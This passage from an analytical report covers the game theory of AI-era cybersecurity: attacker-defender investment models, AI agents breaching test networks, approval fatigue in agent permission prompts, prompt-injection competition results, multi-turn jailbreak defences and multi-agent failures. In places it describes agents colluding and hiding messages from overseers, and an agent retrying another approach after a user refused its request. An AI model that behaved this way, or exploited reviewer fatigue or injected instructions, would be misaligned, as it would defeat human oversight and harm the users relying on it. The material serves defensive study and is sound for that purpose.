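The first term measures what the attacker gains from stronger attacks. The second measures what the attacker gains from making the defence less effective, and it grows with d because learning to evade a defence helps the attacker more when the defender relies on it more. The ratio may therefore start below 1, where a unit of defence has more effect than a unit of attack, and rise above 1 as the defender invests. The ratio does not account for prices. An attacker whose units of investment are half as effective as the defender's but cost a tenth as much still gets more effect per dollar.

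### Sharing information across attack surfaces

The company has many attack surfaces, meaning places where an attacker might get in, such as mail, laptops, cloud accounts and the agent itself. Its security team has a limited capacity to make sense of the alerts they produce. Bono lets N surfaces share this capacity and uses γ for how well information from one surface helps to detect attacks on another. A value of 0 means that it is useless elsewhere, and 1 means that it is as useful elsewhere as where it came from. Before either side invests, the ratio is

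R₀ = αN^ρ / (δ₀s × [1 + γ(N − 1)])

where α is the initial growth rate of h, and δ₀ is the defence's effectiveness before the attacker adapts. The exponent ρ shows how much the surfaces compete for the team's capacity. At ρ = 1 each of N surfaces gets only 1/N of it, as when a fixed number of analysts have to watch everything. The table uses ρ = 1 and a ratio of 0.5 for a single surface.

| Surfaces | R₀ with no sharing (γ = 0) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | Full sharing (γ = 1) |
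|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With full sharing, the ratio does not depend on the number of surfaces. Full sharing is an extreme case, because a suspicious login on a cloud account rarely provides as much information about the company's laptops as the laptops' own alerts do. But when there are many surfaces, partial sharing achieves most of the same reduction. With 100 surfaces, even γ = 0.1 reduces the ratio by more than nine tenths.

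However, the ratio compares only the two sides' investments, so the total risk can still grow with the number of surfaces. If each surface has an independent 5% chance of a breach, a company with ten surfaces has about a 40% chance of at least one breach. Switching off systems that nobody needs therefore remains necessary even when defenders share information.

Attackers may also respond by leaving fewer traces for defenders to connect. Bono argues that if a company links its signals well, attackers will shift from complex campaigns across many surfaces to simpler attacks on one. An attacker who badly wants a particular target would then keep attacking it, but with a less powerful method.

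Companies can also share information with each other, but Bono expects them to share too little. Suppose a company spends $3,000 preparing a report on a new attack, and the report saves $1,000 for each of ten companies, including the one that wrote it. Together the ten would gain $7,000, but the company writing the report would lose $2,000, so it will not write it unless the others pay or reciprocate. Economists call a report like this a public good because everyone benefits whether or not they helped pay for it.

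Bono also argues that companies spend too much on private defences, since an attacker who finds one company well protected moves on to another. Neither argument is a formal result of the model, and the second is weaker because it assumes that the attacker always has another target worth attacking. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, enough defence makes the attacker give up, and if many companies defended themselves that well, total attacks would fall.

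### A gap in the uniqueness proof

Bono claims that the arms race has at most one Nash equilibrium in which both sides invest, as long as √(h/δ) grows at a decreasing rate as the attacker invests more. In a Nash equilibrium, each side takes the other's investment as given. But the proof substitutes the defender's best response into the attacker's payoff before finding the attacker's best choice, so it treats the attacker as moving first and expecting the defender to react.

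The two games have different solutions. In an example with q₀ = 0.5, h(a) = √(1 + a), δ(a) = 1/(1 + a) and s = 1, a breach costs the defender 100 times the price of a unit of defence and earns the attacker 20 times the price of a unit of attack. An attacker who moves first invests in about 4.1 units and succeeds 34% of the time. If both sides choose at once, the attacker invests in about 4.9 units and succeeds 38% of the time. The attacker invests less when moving first because a larger investment would provoke more defence.

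The conclusion still holds for the erosion function that Bono uses as an illustration, δ(a) = δ₀/(1 + βa), where β sets how quickly the defence wears down. In the simultaneous game, each player's marginal gain must equal its marginal cost. Dividing the attacker's condition by the defender's, and then using the defender's condition to eliminate d, gives

(√w)′ × (√C − q₀√w) = a constant, where w = h(a)(1 + βa)

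C is another constant, which depends on the defender's loss and costs. Wherever both sides invest, both factors on the left are positive and shrink as a grows, so their product can equal the constant on the right for at most one value of a. There is therefore at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest.

This argument works only for that form of δ. For the other functions that Bono's theorem covers, the equilibrium may still be unique, but the published proof does not establish it. Bono's next result, that the two sides reach the same equilibrium from any starting point, assumes uniqueness, so its proof has the same gap. The arms race ratio and the results on sharing do not depend on either claim.

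### What the test networks measure

Researchers have not measured the rates in these models for real companies. The best evidence about attackers comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how quickly AI models have improved on them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

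According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The missing security team matters most when comparing these results with the models. In Majumdar and Chavan's formula, an attacker who faces a discovery rate of zero always wins, however little effort they make. A perfect record on an unwatched network is therefore weak evidence of how often the same agent would beat a defender who is trying to stop it. If an attack takes an average of six hours and the defenders would need an average of two to notice and expel the intruder, the formula gives the attacker a 25% chance of finishing first.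 If the defenders need 12 hours, the chance is 67%.

The tests are more informative about the attacker's costs. A human team would probably charge far more than $50 to break into a hardened network, so these models have greatly reduced c for anyone who can use them without safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised the institute on its harder ranges, responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

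### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders are also using AI to look for weaknesses. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives partners access to its Mythos model so they can search important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results.

The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and considered the results a failure. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings, while the number of fixes rose by 15.

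The 217 fixes amount to about 4% of the 5,087 weaknesses that the ledger marked as disclosed, although VulnCheck suspects that a bug inflates the number disclosed. The fixes amount to only 0.6% of the 37,966 candidates, but this share makes the record look worse than it is, because nobody has checked most of the candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009.

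The 4% figure may understate the project's results. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out weaknesses that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software weaknesses (CVEs) to Anthropic. Maintainers often publish such an entry along with a fix, so the ledger has probably missed some repairs.

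Reviewers check candidate vulnerabilities much more slowly than Anthropic's models find them. Over those eight weeks, the models produced about 215 new candidates a day. From late August to early November, reviewers checked about 20 a day. At that rate, they would need more than four years to clear the existing queue, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its human capacity to validate findings is the bottleneck.

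The new service, OSS Scanner, sends its reports to projects that request them, so the projects' maintainers do much of the checking. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess the other nine. This is only one project, but it shows why the 94% confirmation rate among reviewed Glasswing findings may not hold for reports that skip Anthropic's review.

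The discovery rate m in Majumdar and Chavan's model counts only weaknesses that the defender has found and neutralised, so unchecked candidates don't count. Suppose AI makes both sides ten times as productive at searching, which raises θ from 2 to 20. If the company's repairs keep pace, m rises from 0.5 to 5 and the chance of compromise stays at 50%. If checking and repair lag behind, so that m only doubles, the chance rises to 78%. Delay also gives others time to find the same flaw. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to about 1,670 in eight weeks. Some of these may be repeats of Anthropic's own findings, but where somebody else found the flaw independently, an attacker could have found it too.

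### Few of the new flaws have been useful to attackers

By early November, the CVE catalogue had gained 93,450 entries in 2026. The total may be high because software has become worse or because people have become better at finding its faults, so it doesn't show on its own whether attackers or defenders are ahead. VulnCheck, which tracks the weaknesses attackers use, found attackers exploiting only 2 of the 442 it attributes to Anthropic, or 0.45%.

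This low share suggests that many of the findings are of little use to attackers. But it also reflects the sample, which includes only flaws that defenders found and reported, not those that attackers found first and kept secret. Attackers may also have easier ways in. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the AI models that broke into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026 used basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials, which repairing obscure bugs does not prevent.

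Martin also reports that by late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is the best evidence against the view that cheaper attacks have already overwhelmed defenders. It doesn't show that defenders are safe, because attackers may need time to adopt new methods and spies try not to be noticed. It also predates the December range results, which involved more capable models.

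### Who gains from AI

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September in the NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically* that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. He wrote that an attacker's problems are largely technical. In Martin's summary of the rest of the argument, an attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as malware contacting its owner, so it can try many approaches and keep whatever works. A defending agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder.

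Mistakes also cost defenders much more than they cost attackers. An attacker who makes 100 attempts, each costing $1 and having a 1% chance of success, can expect one success for $100. If the company's agent installs 100 patches, each with a 1% chance of taking the order server down for a day at a cost of $50,000, the company can expect to lose $50,000. Chismon concludes that a person has to evaluate and take responsibility for each defensive action, which slows the defence. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) likewise argues that attackers suffer less when AI fails, especially if they don't care about collateral damage.

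The case for defenders starts from their control over the network. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several of their advantages, including being able to decide how the network is laid out, monitor it, and make systems able to recover. Attackers need time and have to get past every defence in their way. A company can also give its agents source code, configuration files and years of logs, while an outsider has to work out the same facts by probing. In the comments on *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, a reader quotes the claim that whoever can see most of a target will find its weaknesses fastest, and replies that this is true only if other things are equal, which they rarely are.

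Layered defence is one example of how this advantage can shrink. If an attacker has to pass five independent layers and each stops half of the attempts that reach it, about 3% of attempts get through. If AI raises the chance of passing each layer to 80%, about 33% get through. A 60% increase in the chance of passing each layer therefore makes the attacker more than ten times as likely to pass all five. Defenders benefit in the same way if they can use AI to strengthen every layer a little.

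The NCSC accepts much of the defenders' case. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems and detect threats. The NCSC is also building a national system called Cyber Shield. According to Computer Weekly, its "red" agents would look for weaknesses and its "blue" agents would defend against them. The NCSC disagrees with the optimists mostly about timing. Chismon thinks AI agents will help defenders, but that nobody yet knows how to make their independent actions safe enough to rely on, so organisations should keep improving their security by ordinary means.

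Evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers have the advantage wherever repair is slow. AI has made searching for flaws easy for both sides, but an attacker can use a flaw at once, while a defender has to check it, write a patch, test the patch and persuade people to install it. Large software makers with their own code and engineers can do this quickly and may well benefit from AI overall. Organisations with old systems and few staff are more exposed. The NCSC said in its *Cyber chief* announcement of November 2026 that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations open to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses. Early access to new models helps defenders search first, but does little for organisations that cannot keep up with the repairs.

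The company can still safely speed up part of its response. The NCSC suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. These criteria support the company's existing rule, which lets the agent isolate an office laptop without approval but not the order server. If half of all compromises involve only machines that the agent can isolate within minutes, the average compromise lasts about half as long, which helps as much as doubling the repair rate. Attackers who learn of the rule will aim for the other machines, so the company also needs someone who can approve isolating the order server at any hour.

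## The user who delegates and approves

The person who approves isolating the order server is also a player in the game, as is anyone who lets an AI agent act for them. Users decide how much authority to grant an agent and how closely to check its work, and attackers can respond to both decisions.

### Delegation as a game

Economists study this relationship as a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who may have different aims and whose knowledge and actions the principal cannot fully observe. In economics, the agent is usually a person, such as a manager who runs a firm for its owners. The principal can check the work, tie rewards to results or grant less authority, but each of these has drawbacks.

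Suppose handing over a task saves a user $10 if the AI agent succeeds and costs $40 if it fails. Delegating pays only if the agent succeeds more than 80% of the time. If it succeeds 70% of the time but reports a confidence of 90%, the user delegates and loses $5 on average. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models this problem with a user who relies on the agent's reported confidence and its reputation, and who sees how the agent performs only on delegated tasks. A user who stops delegating therefore stops learning whether the reports are accurate.

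*The Oversight Game* (2025) gives the agent a choice between acting and asking, and the human a choice between trusting and overseeing. The human in this model cannot override an agent that acts without asking, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask. The company can avoid this dependence by having its permission system, rather than the agent, determine which actions need approval.

### The confused deputy

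The confused deputy attack is named after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents.

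Researchers use the term "confused deputy" in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, the person giving the order lacks a permission that the agent has. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who cannot open the personnel database but asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The remedy is to make the agent act with the employee's permissions instead of its own. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the broad sense, in which text from an outsider manipulates an agent into misusing its legitimate authority. Limiting the agent to the user's permissions doesn't prevent this. If a security manager asks the agent to clear the mailbox and a hostile message gets it to revoke credentials, the manager's own permissions allow the revocation.

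Prompt injection creates a game with three players. The user grants authority and decides what to check, the attacker decides what to write, and the agent acts on text from both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the severity of an injection grows with the authority the agent has at that moment. The attacker can also target the user's judgment. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes attacks in which a person approves a harmful action without properly checking it because the agent has presented it as urgent.

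### When reading a request pays

Suppose an employee has to approve each of the agent's requests. Reading a request carefully takes $1 of working time and catches 80% of harmful requests. One request in 10,000 is harmful, and approving it costs the company $50,000, so approving everything unread costs an average of $5 per request. Reading is worthwhile because it prevents $4 of this expected harm for $1, and $1 of expected harm per request remains.

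Now the company installs a filter that removes 80% of attacks before they reach the agent. Only one request in 50,000 is then harmful, so approving everything unread causes an expected $1 of harm per request. Reading would prevent 80 cents of that harm, which is less than the reading costs. An employee who weighs this correctly stops reading, which saves time but leaves the expected harm at $1 per request, the same as before the filter.

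A weaker filter would have made the company safer. Reading requests is worthwhile as long as more than one in 40,000 is harmful. A filter that removed only 60% of attacks would leave enough harmful requests for the employee to keep reading, and the expected harm would fall to 40 cents.

The employee's incentives may also differ from the company's. If approving a harmful request costs the employee only the equivalent of $5,000 in blame, reading a request saves them an expected 40 cents, so they have no reason to read even without a filter.

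Attackers who respond will send more attacks when each one is more likely to succeed. Suppose the number of attacks is proportional to the chance of success, as it was in the earlier example where each further attempt cost the attacker more. The filter then makes no difference to the number of attacks. Before it, the reader missed 20% of them. Behind it, nobody reads, but only 20% get through. The attackers' response does, however, change which policy is best for the company:

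| Filter | Requests read | Chance that an attack succeeds | Harm plus reading cost, fixed number of attacks | Harm plus reading cost, attackers respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| None | All | 20% | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Removes 80% | None | 20% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Removes 80% | Half, at random | 12% | $1.10 | $0.86 |
| Removes 80% | All | 4% | $1.20 | $1.04 |

If attackers respond to the company's policy, reading half the requests behind the filter is the cheapest of these policies because it deters attacks as well as catching them. But an employee still has no reason to read any single request, since reading one barely affects how many attacks arrive. The company therefore has to commit to the policy, for example by having software choose which requests need a written justification, and attackers have to learn of it.

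Attackers may also rewrite their messages to get past the filter. If the filter then stops only half of them and nobody is reading, the other half succeed. Attackers send two and a half times as many attacks, and the expected harm rises from $1 to $6.25 per request.

### How people use approval

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an acceptance rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. A perfect reader in the example above would approve 99.99% of requests, so a high rate does not by itself prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back when a question seems worth their attention.

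In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At a catch rate of 13.6%, even without a filter, reading in the example above would prevent only 68 cents of harm per request, which is less than the reading costs. Careful reading may catch much more, since some testers probably clicked without reading and none had their own systems at stake.

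An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that it allowed, so the commands it missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too. Anthropic has since made the check the default for many users, so it has an interest in this result. The check did worse in Anthropic's own earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 risky actions that agents had attempted in real work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

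In the earlier example, a check that stops 89% of harmful requests would leave 55 cents of expected harm per request. A careful reader who catches 80% of the harmful requests that get past the check would prevent 44 cents of that harm. Reading would be worth the reader's time only if more than one in 4,400 of the agent's requests were harmful before the check. That might be true of rare, drastic actions such as isolating the order server, but probably not of routine ones.

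Experience changes how people supervise agents. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of another Anthropic study from early 2026, new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. Stepping in only then can work for a long coding task, but it is too late if the agent has already sent a password to a stranger.

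*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer who trusted the agents more would approve more but inspect just as closely. But the approval model suggests that justified trust could also reduce inspection, since a rational reader reads less when harmful requests become rarer. Approvals rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which is stronger evidence against the idea that the agents simply improved. The study did not measure the code's quality, so it cannot show whether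 reviewers became too lenient.

Asking for approval more often can make it less effective. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. When a guard sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by placing a harmful request after many routine ones. After 50 routine actions, the harmful request succeeded 40% of the time under a policy that sent most actions for review, and never under a more selective policy. Turan assumed how the reviewer's reliability would decline instead of measuring it. Anthropic's testers also got worse as prompts accumulated, but they were unreliable from the start.

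Poor approval prompts take more effort to read and are less useful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command instead of what the command would do to the files. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. If a user catches each version of a harmful request 80% of the time and the agent tries five versions, at least one gets through 67% of the time.

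A company can check whether its approvers are paying attention by planting known errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. The planted errors also give approvers a reason to read. If one request in 100 is a test and missing it costs the employee the equivalent of $200, reading a request prevents $1.60 of expected loss for $1 of effort.

### What attackers achieve in competitions

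Organisers of public competitions have paid people to attack agents and counted the results. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) collected 208,095 different attacks on an email assistant from 839 participants. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. More than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Attacks through outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. This suggests that text from third parties deserves more suspicion than text from the user.

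*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that used only attacks through outside material. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it, so a user who read only the answer would not have noticed the attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents using specialised tools, 3.1% against those operating a computer through its screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

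Even a 0.5% success rate is high if the attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 39%. Real attempts are not independent, since participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Real attackers would probably also succeed less often per attempt than those in the competition, who saw the whole conversation before writing their text. The organisers had also asked for additional safety filters to be turned off.

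More capable models were not reliably harder to attack: Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between attack success rates and models' scores on a difficult science test. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but no attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses therefore does best to develop attacks against the most resistant model.

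Newer models do better on at least some tests. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the automated check on. With a similar check, 5.8% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. The testers had prepared the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the systems they tested, so a determined attacker might do better.

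### Attacks through conversation

Attackers can also talk to a model directly, adjusting each message to its last reply, to obtain something its developer has forbidden. A successful attempt is called a jailbreak. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models the conversation as a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader. In each round, the defender accepts, refuses or redirects the latest message, and the attacker sees the reply before writing the next one. A jailbreak scores 1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, and any other outcome scores 0 for both. A redirection that looks safe may still be a mistake if it gives the attacker an opening in the next round.

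In principle, the defender could find the best replies by working backwards from the end of the conversation. Nobody can list every possible message, so Han and Zhu examine only messages similar to the current one. Let v be 1 if the current message succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let v̄ be the average success of similar messages. A conversation is in local equilibrium if v = 0 and

v̄ ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. If v = 1, the defender has already failed. If v = 0 but v̄ is high, the conversation is in a state that Han and Zhu call fragile safety, because the current message failed but many variations would work.

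The average, v̄, is a weak standard. If one in 100 similar messages works, v̄ is 0.01, but an attacker with enough patience will find that message. The payoffs also give the defender no reason to be useful. Refusing a harmless request carries no penalty, so a defender who refused everything would get the best possible score.

Han and Zhu's defence simulates the attacker's possible next messages, remembers those that would succeed and blocks anything similar. Against the stronger of two simulated attackers, it reduced the average number of jailbreaks of DeepSeek-V3 by 71% after 50 rounds, 62% after 100 and 50% after 200 (from 79.0 to 39.4), so it became less effective as the attacker persisted. With three other models, it prevented between 20% and 42% of jailbreaks over 100 rounds. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that the defence rarely obstructs honest users, but they did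 not test it on any.

### Training the model or limiting its authority

A defender can train a model to ignore injected instructions, or limit what the agent may do even if the model obeys them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed tests often greatly overstate how well published defences work against attackers who adapt, although some defences that limit the agent's actions held up.

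Training can make attacks succeed much less often without restricting what the agent can do for its user, but it offers no guarantee. Participants in the 2026 competition broke all 13 models, including one that Meta had trained specifically to resist injection. Limits on the agent's authority can provide a guarantee for the actions they cover, but they usually make the agent less useful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines separate requirements for how a system behaves with and without an attacker. If the only requirement covered behavior under attack, an agent that did nothing would meet it.

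Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) measured this tradeoff in *CapLite* on 15 freely downloadable models, most of them small. Four of the defences make the agent's own model write the rules that ordinary software then enforces. Progent has it write a list of permissions, IPIGuard a plan of tool calls, and DRIFT a plan with a checklist of permitted values. CaMeL has it write a program and tracks where each piece of data in the program came from. The researchers' own system, CapLite, derives its rules from the tool descriptions. Before the agent reads any outside material, CapLite fixes which changes the agent will make, and it allows a change only if the user's request states whom or what the change affects.

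| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.9% |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.1% |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% |

Suppose a completed task is worth $10 and attackers target one task in 1,000. CapLite then reduces the value of useful work by about $3.13 per task compared with no defence, so it is worth using only if a successful attack costs more than about $19,000. A company might accept that loss for an agent that can revoke credentials but not for one that sorts newsletters.

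This drawback may be smaller with stronger models, since the small ones often wrote programs for CaMeL that would not run. CaMeL also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats documenting these formats as a modest, one-time job. With Progent, however, the share of attacks that got through rose from 3.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% for the largest, because larger models followed injections more often and did not write correspondingly better rules.

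*INFUSE* (2026) reached nearly the opposite result. In one of its experiments, a specially trained model was the only added defence that measurably improved security, while Progent reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of four models. The researchers tested their own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL, so the results show that limits on authority are easy to implement badly, but don't show that they cannot work. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found similar failures in four popular agents, all of which enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level as the part that processed outside input. Pirch and colleagues recommend treating the model like an untrusted user of a computer, with only the permissions it needs and a separate program to enforce them.

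Training and enforcement work well together. Alpay and Alpay bound the chance of a forbidden action by roughly the product of the chances that hostile text reaches the model, that the model then proposes the action, and that the final check misses it. If these are 20%, 5% and 10%, the bound is 0.1%. Training reduces the second chance, and better enforcement reduces the third. Removing a permission makes the third chance zero for that action, provided the enforcement works.

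Even with CapLite, hostile text can still influence the wording of a message or the agent's final answer, and could mislead a person who relies on that answer. CapLite also suits the company's agent badly, because the agent has to act on machines and accounts it finds in alerts. An instruction to deal with whatever is in the mailbox names none of them, so CapLite would require confirmation each time and bring back the approval problem. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often on such open-ended requests, where the user lets the material the agent reads determine what it does.

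The company can instead have its permission system limit the total damage, for example by letting the agent revoke at most three accounts an hour without approval, and never those of the security team. But permissions set in advance may not fit later circumstances, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also notes. If an intruder really has stolen 40 passwords, the agent will have to stop after revoking three accounts and ask for approval.

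## Many agents at once

Suppose the company divides its agent's work between two agents. The first reads the mailbox and writes summaries but cannot change anything. The second can revoke credentials but reads only those summaries. The two together are less secure than each seems alone, because if a hostile instruction in an email ends up in a summary, it reaches an agent that can carry it out. The instruction also appears to come from a trusted source. Each agent seems secure alone because the first cannot act on such an instruction and outsiders cannot write to the second.

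*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes security in multi-agent systems as non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. This can happen without an attacker, for example when an agent with access to personnel files passes a revealing summary to one without it. Attackers can also combine models deliberately. In a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, an attacker divided the task of writing vulnerable code between Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but refused harmful requests, and a weaker Llama 2 model with its safeguards broken. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time.

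### Four ways to fail together

Agents collude when they coordinate against the wishes of the people responsible for them, usually in secret. In contagion, a compromise passes from one agent to the next, as with a computer worm. In a cascading failure, one agent's failure makes others fail even though nobody has compromised them. Agents with a shared weakness can fail together even if they have no contact with each other. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues treat contagion as a kind of cascade, but the two need different remedies.

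| Failure | Example in the company | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Two agents hide a forbidden action from the auditor | Limits on what they could achieve together |
| Contagion | A hostile instruction spreads through agents' messages | Fewer contacts, less trust in messages |
| Cascading failure | One agent isolates a server, and others mistake the silence for an attack and isolate more | Spare capacity, limits on automatic responses |
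| Shared weakness | One message fools every agent built on the same model | Different models, permissions enforced outside the model |

Overseers cannot reliably detect collusion by reading agents' messages. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe experiments in which language models hid messages in ordinary text by slightly changing the wording. They also describe mathematical schemes that make such messages statistically undetectable. They therefore recommend limiting the harm that undetected coordination could do.

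A compromise can spread widely among agents if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. Suppose each compromised agent writes to ten others and each recipient obeys with probability 8%. The average is then 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, agents in total. If recipients obey 12% of the time, the average is 1.2, and the outbreak can grow until it runs out of new agents. Reducing each agent's contacts from ten to eight would lower the average to 0.96.

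Having fewer contacts doesn't protect agents from a shared weakness, and Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that the risk from a flaw in a common model remains however large the fleet of agents becomes. Using several models lowers the risk of losing the whole fleet but raises the risk of losing part of it. If each model has a 1% chance per year of being defeated by a new attack, a company that uses one model has a 1% chance of losing all its agents. If it divides them equally between two models with independent flaws, that chance falls to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to almost 2%. The division is worthwhile if the company can keep working with half its agents. However, real flaws are not independent. In the prompt-injection competition described earlier, attacks that defeated the most resistant model often worked on others too.

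A widely used model is also a more attractive target. If an attack costs $50,000 to develop and earns $100 per agent, it loses money against 400 agents but makes a profit against 600. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the system-wide risk and that companies have to limit their dependence on any single model in advance. For irreversible harm, this conclusion follows almost directly from their assumption that review cannot intercept the harmful action. Monitoring may be more effective in systems where that assumption is false, such as one that delays every revocation by a minute.

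### The interdependent security game

When a security breach can spread from one company to another, each company has less reason to protect itself. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described this problem in 2003 as the interdependent security game. One of their examples was an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but also carries bags transferred from an airline that doesn't screen them.

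Suppose the agents of two companies exchange data and credentials. Each company faces a 20% chance of a direct breach, which it can prevent by paying for protection. An unprotected partner also has a 30% chance of passing on a breach, which the company's own protection does not stop. This chance can be higher than 20% because a hostile message may travel through the partner's agent without harming the partner. A breached company loses 100, whether the breach comes by one route or both.

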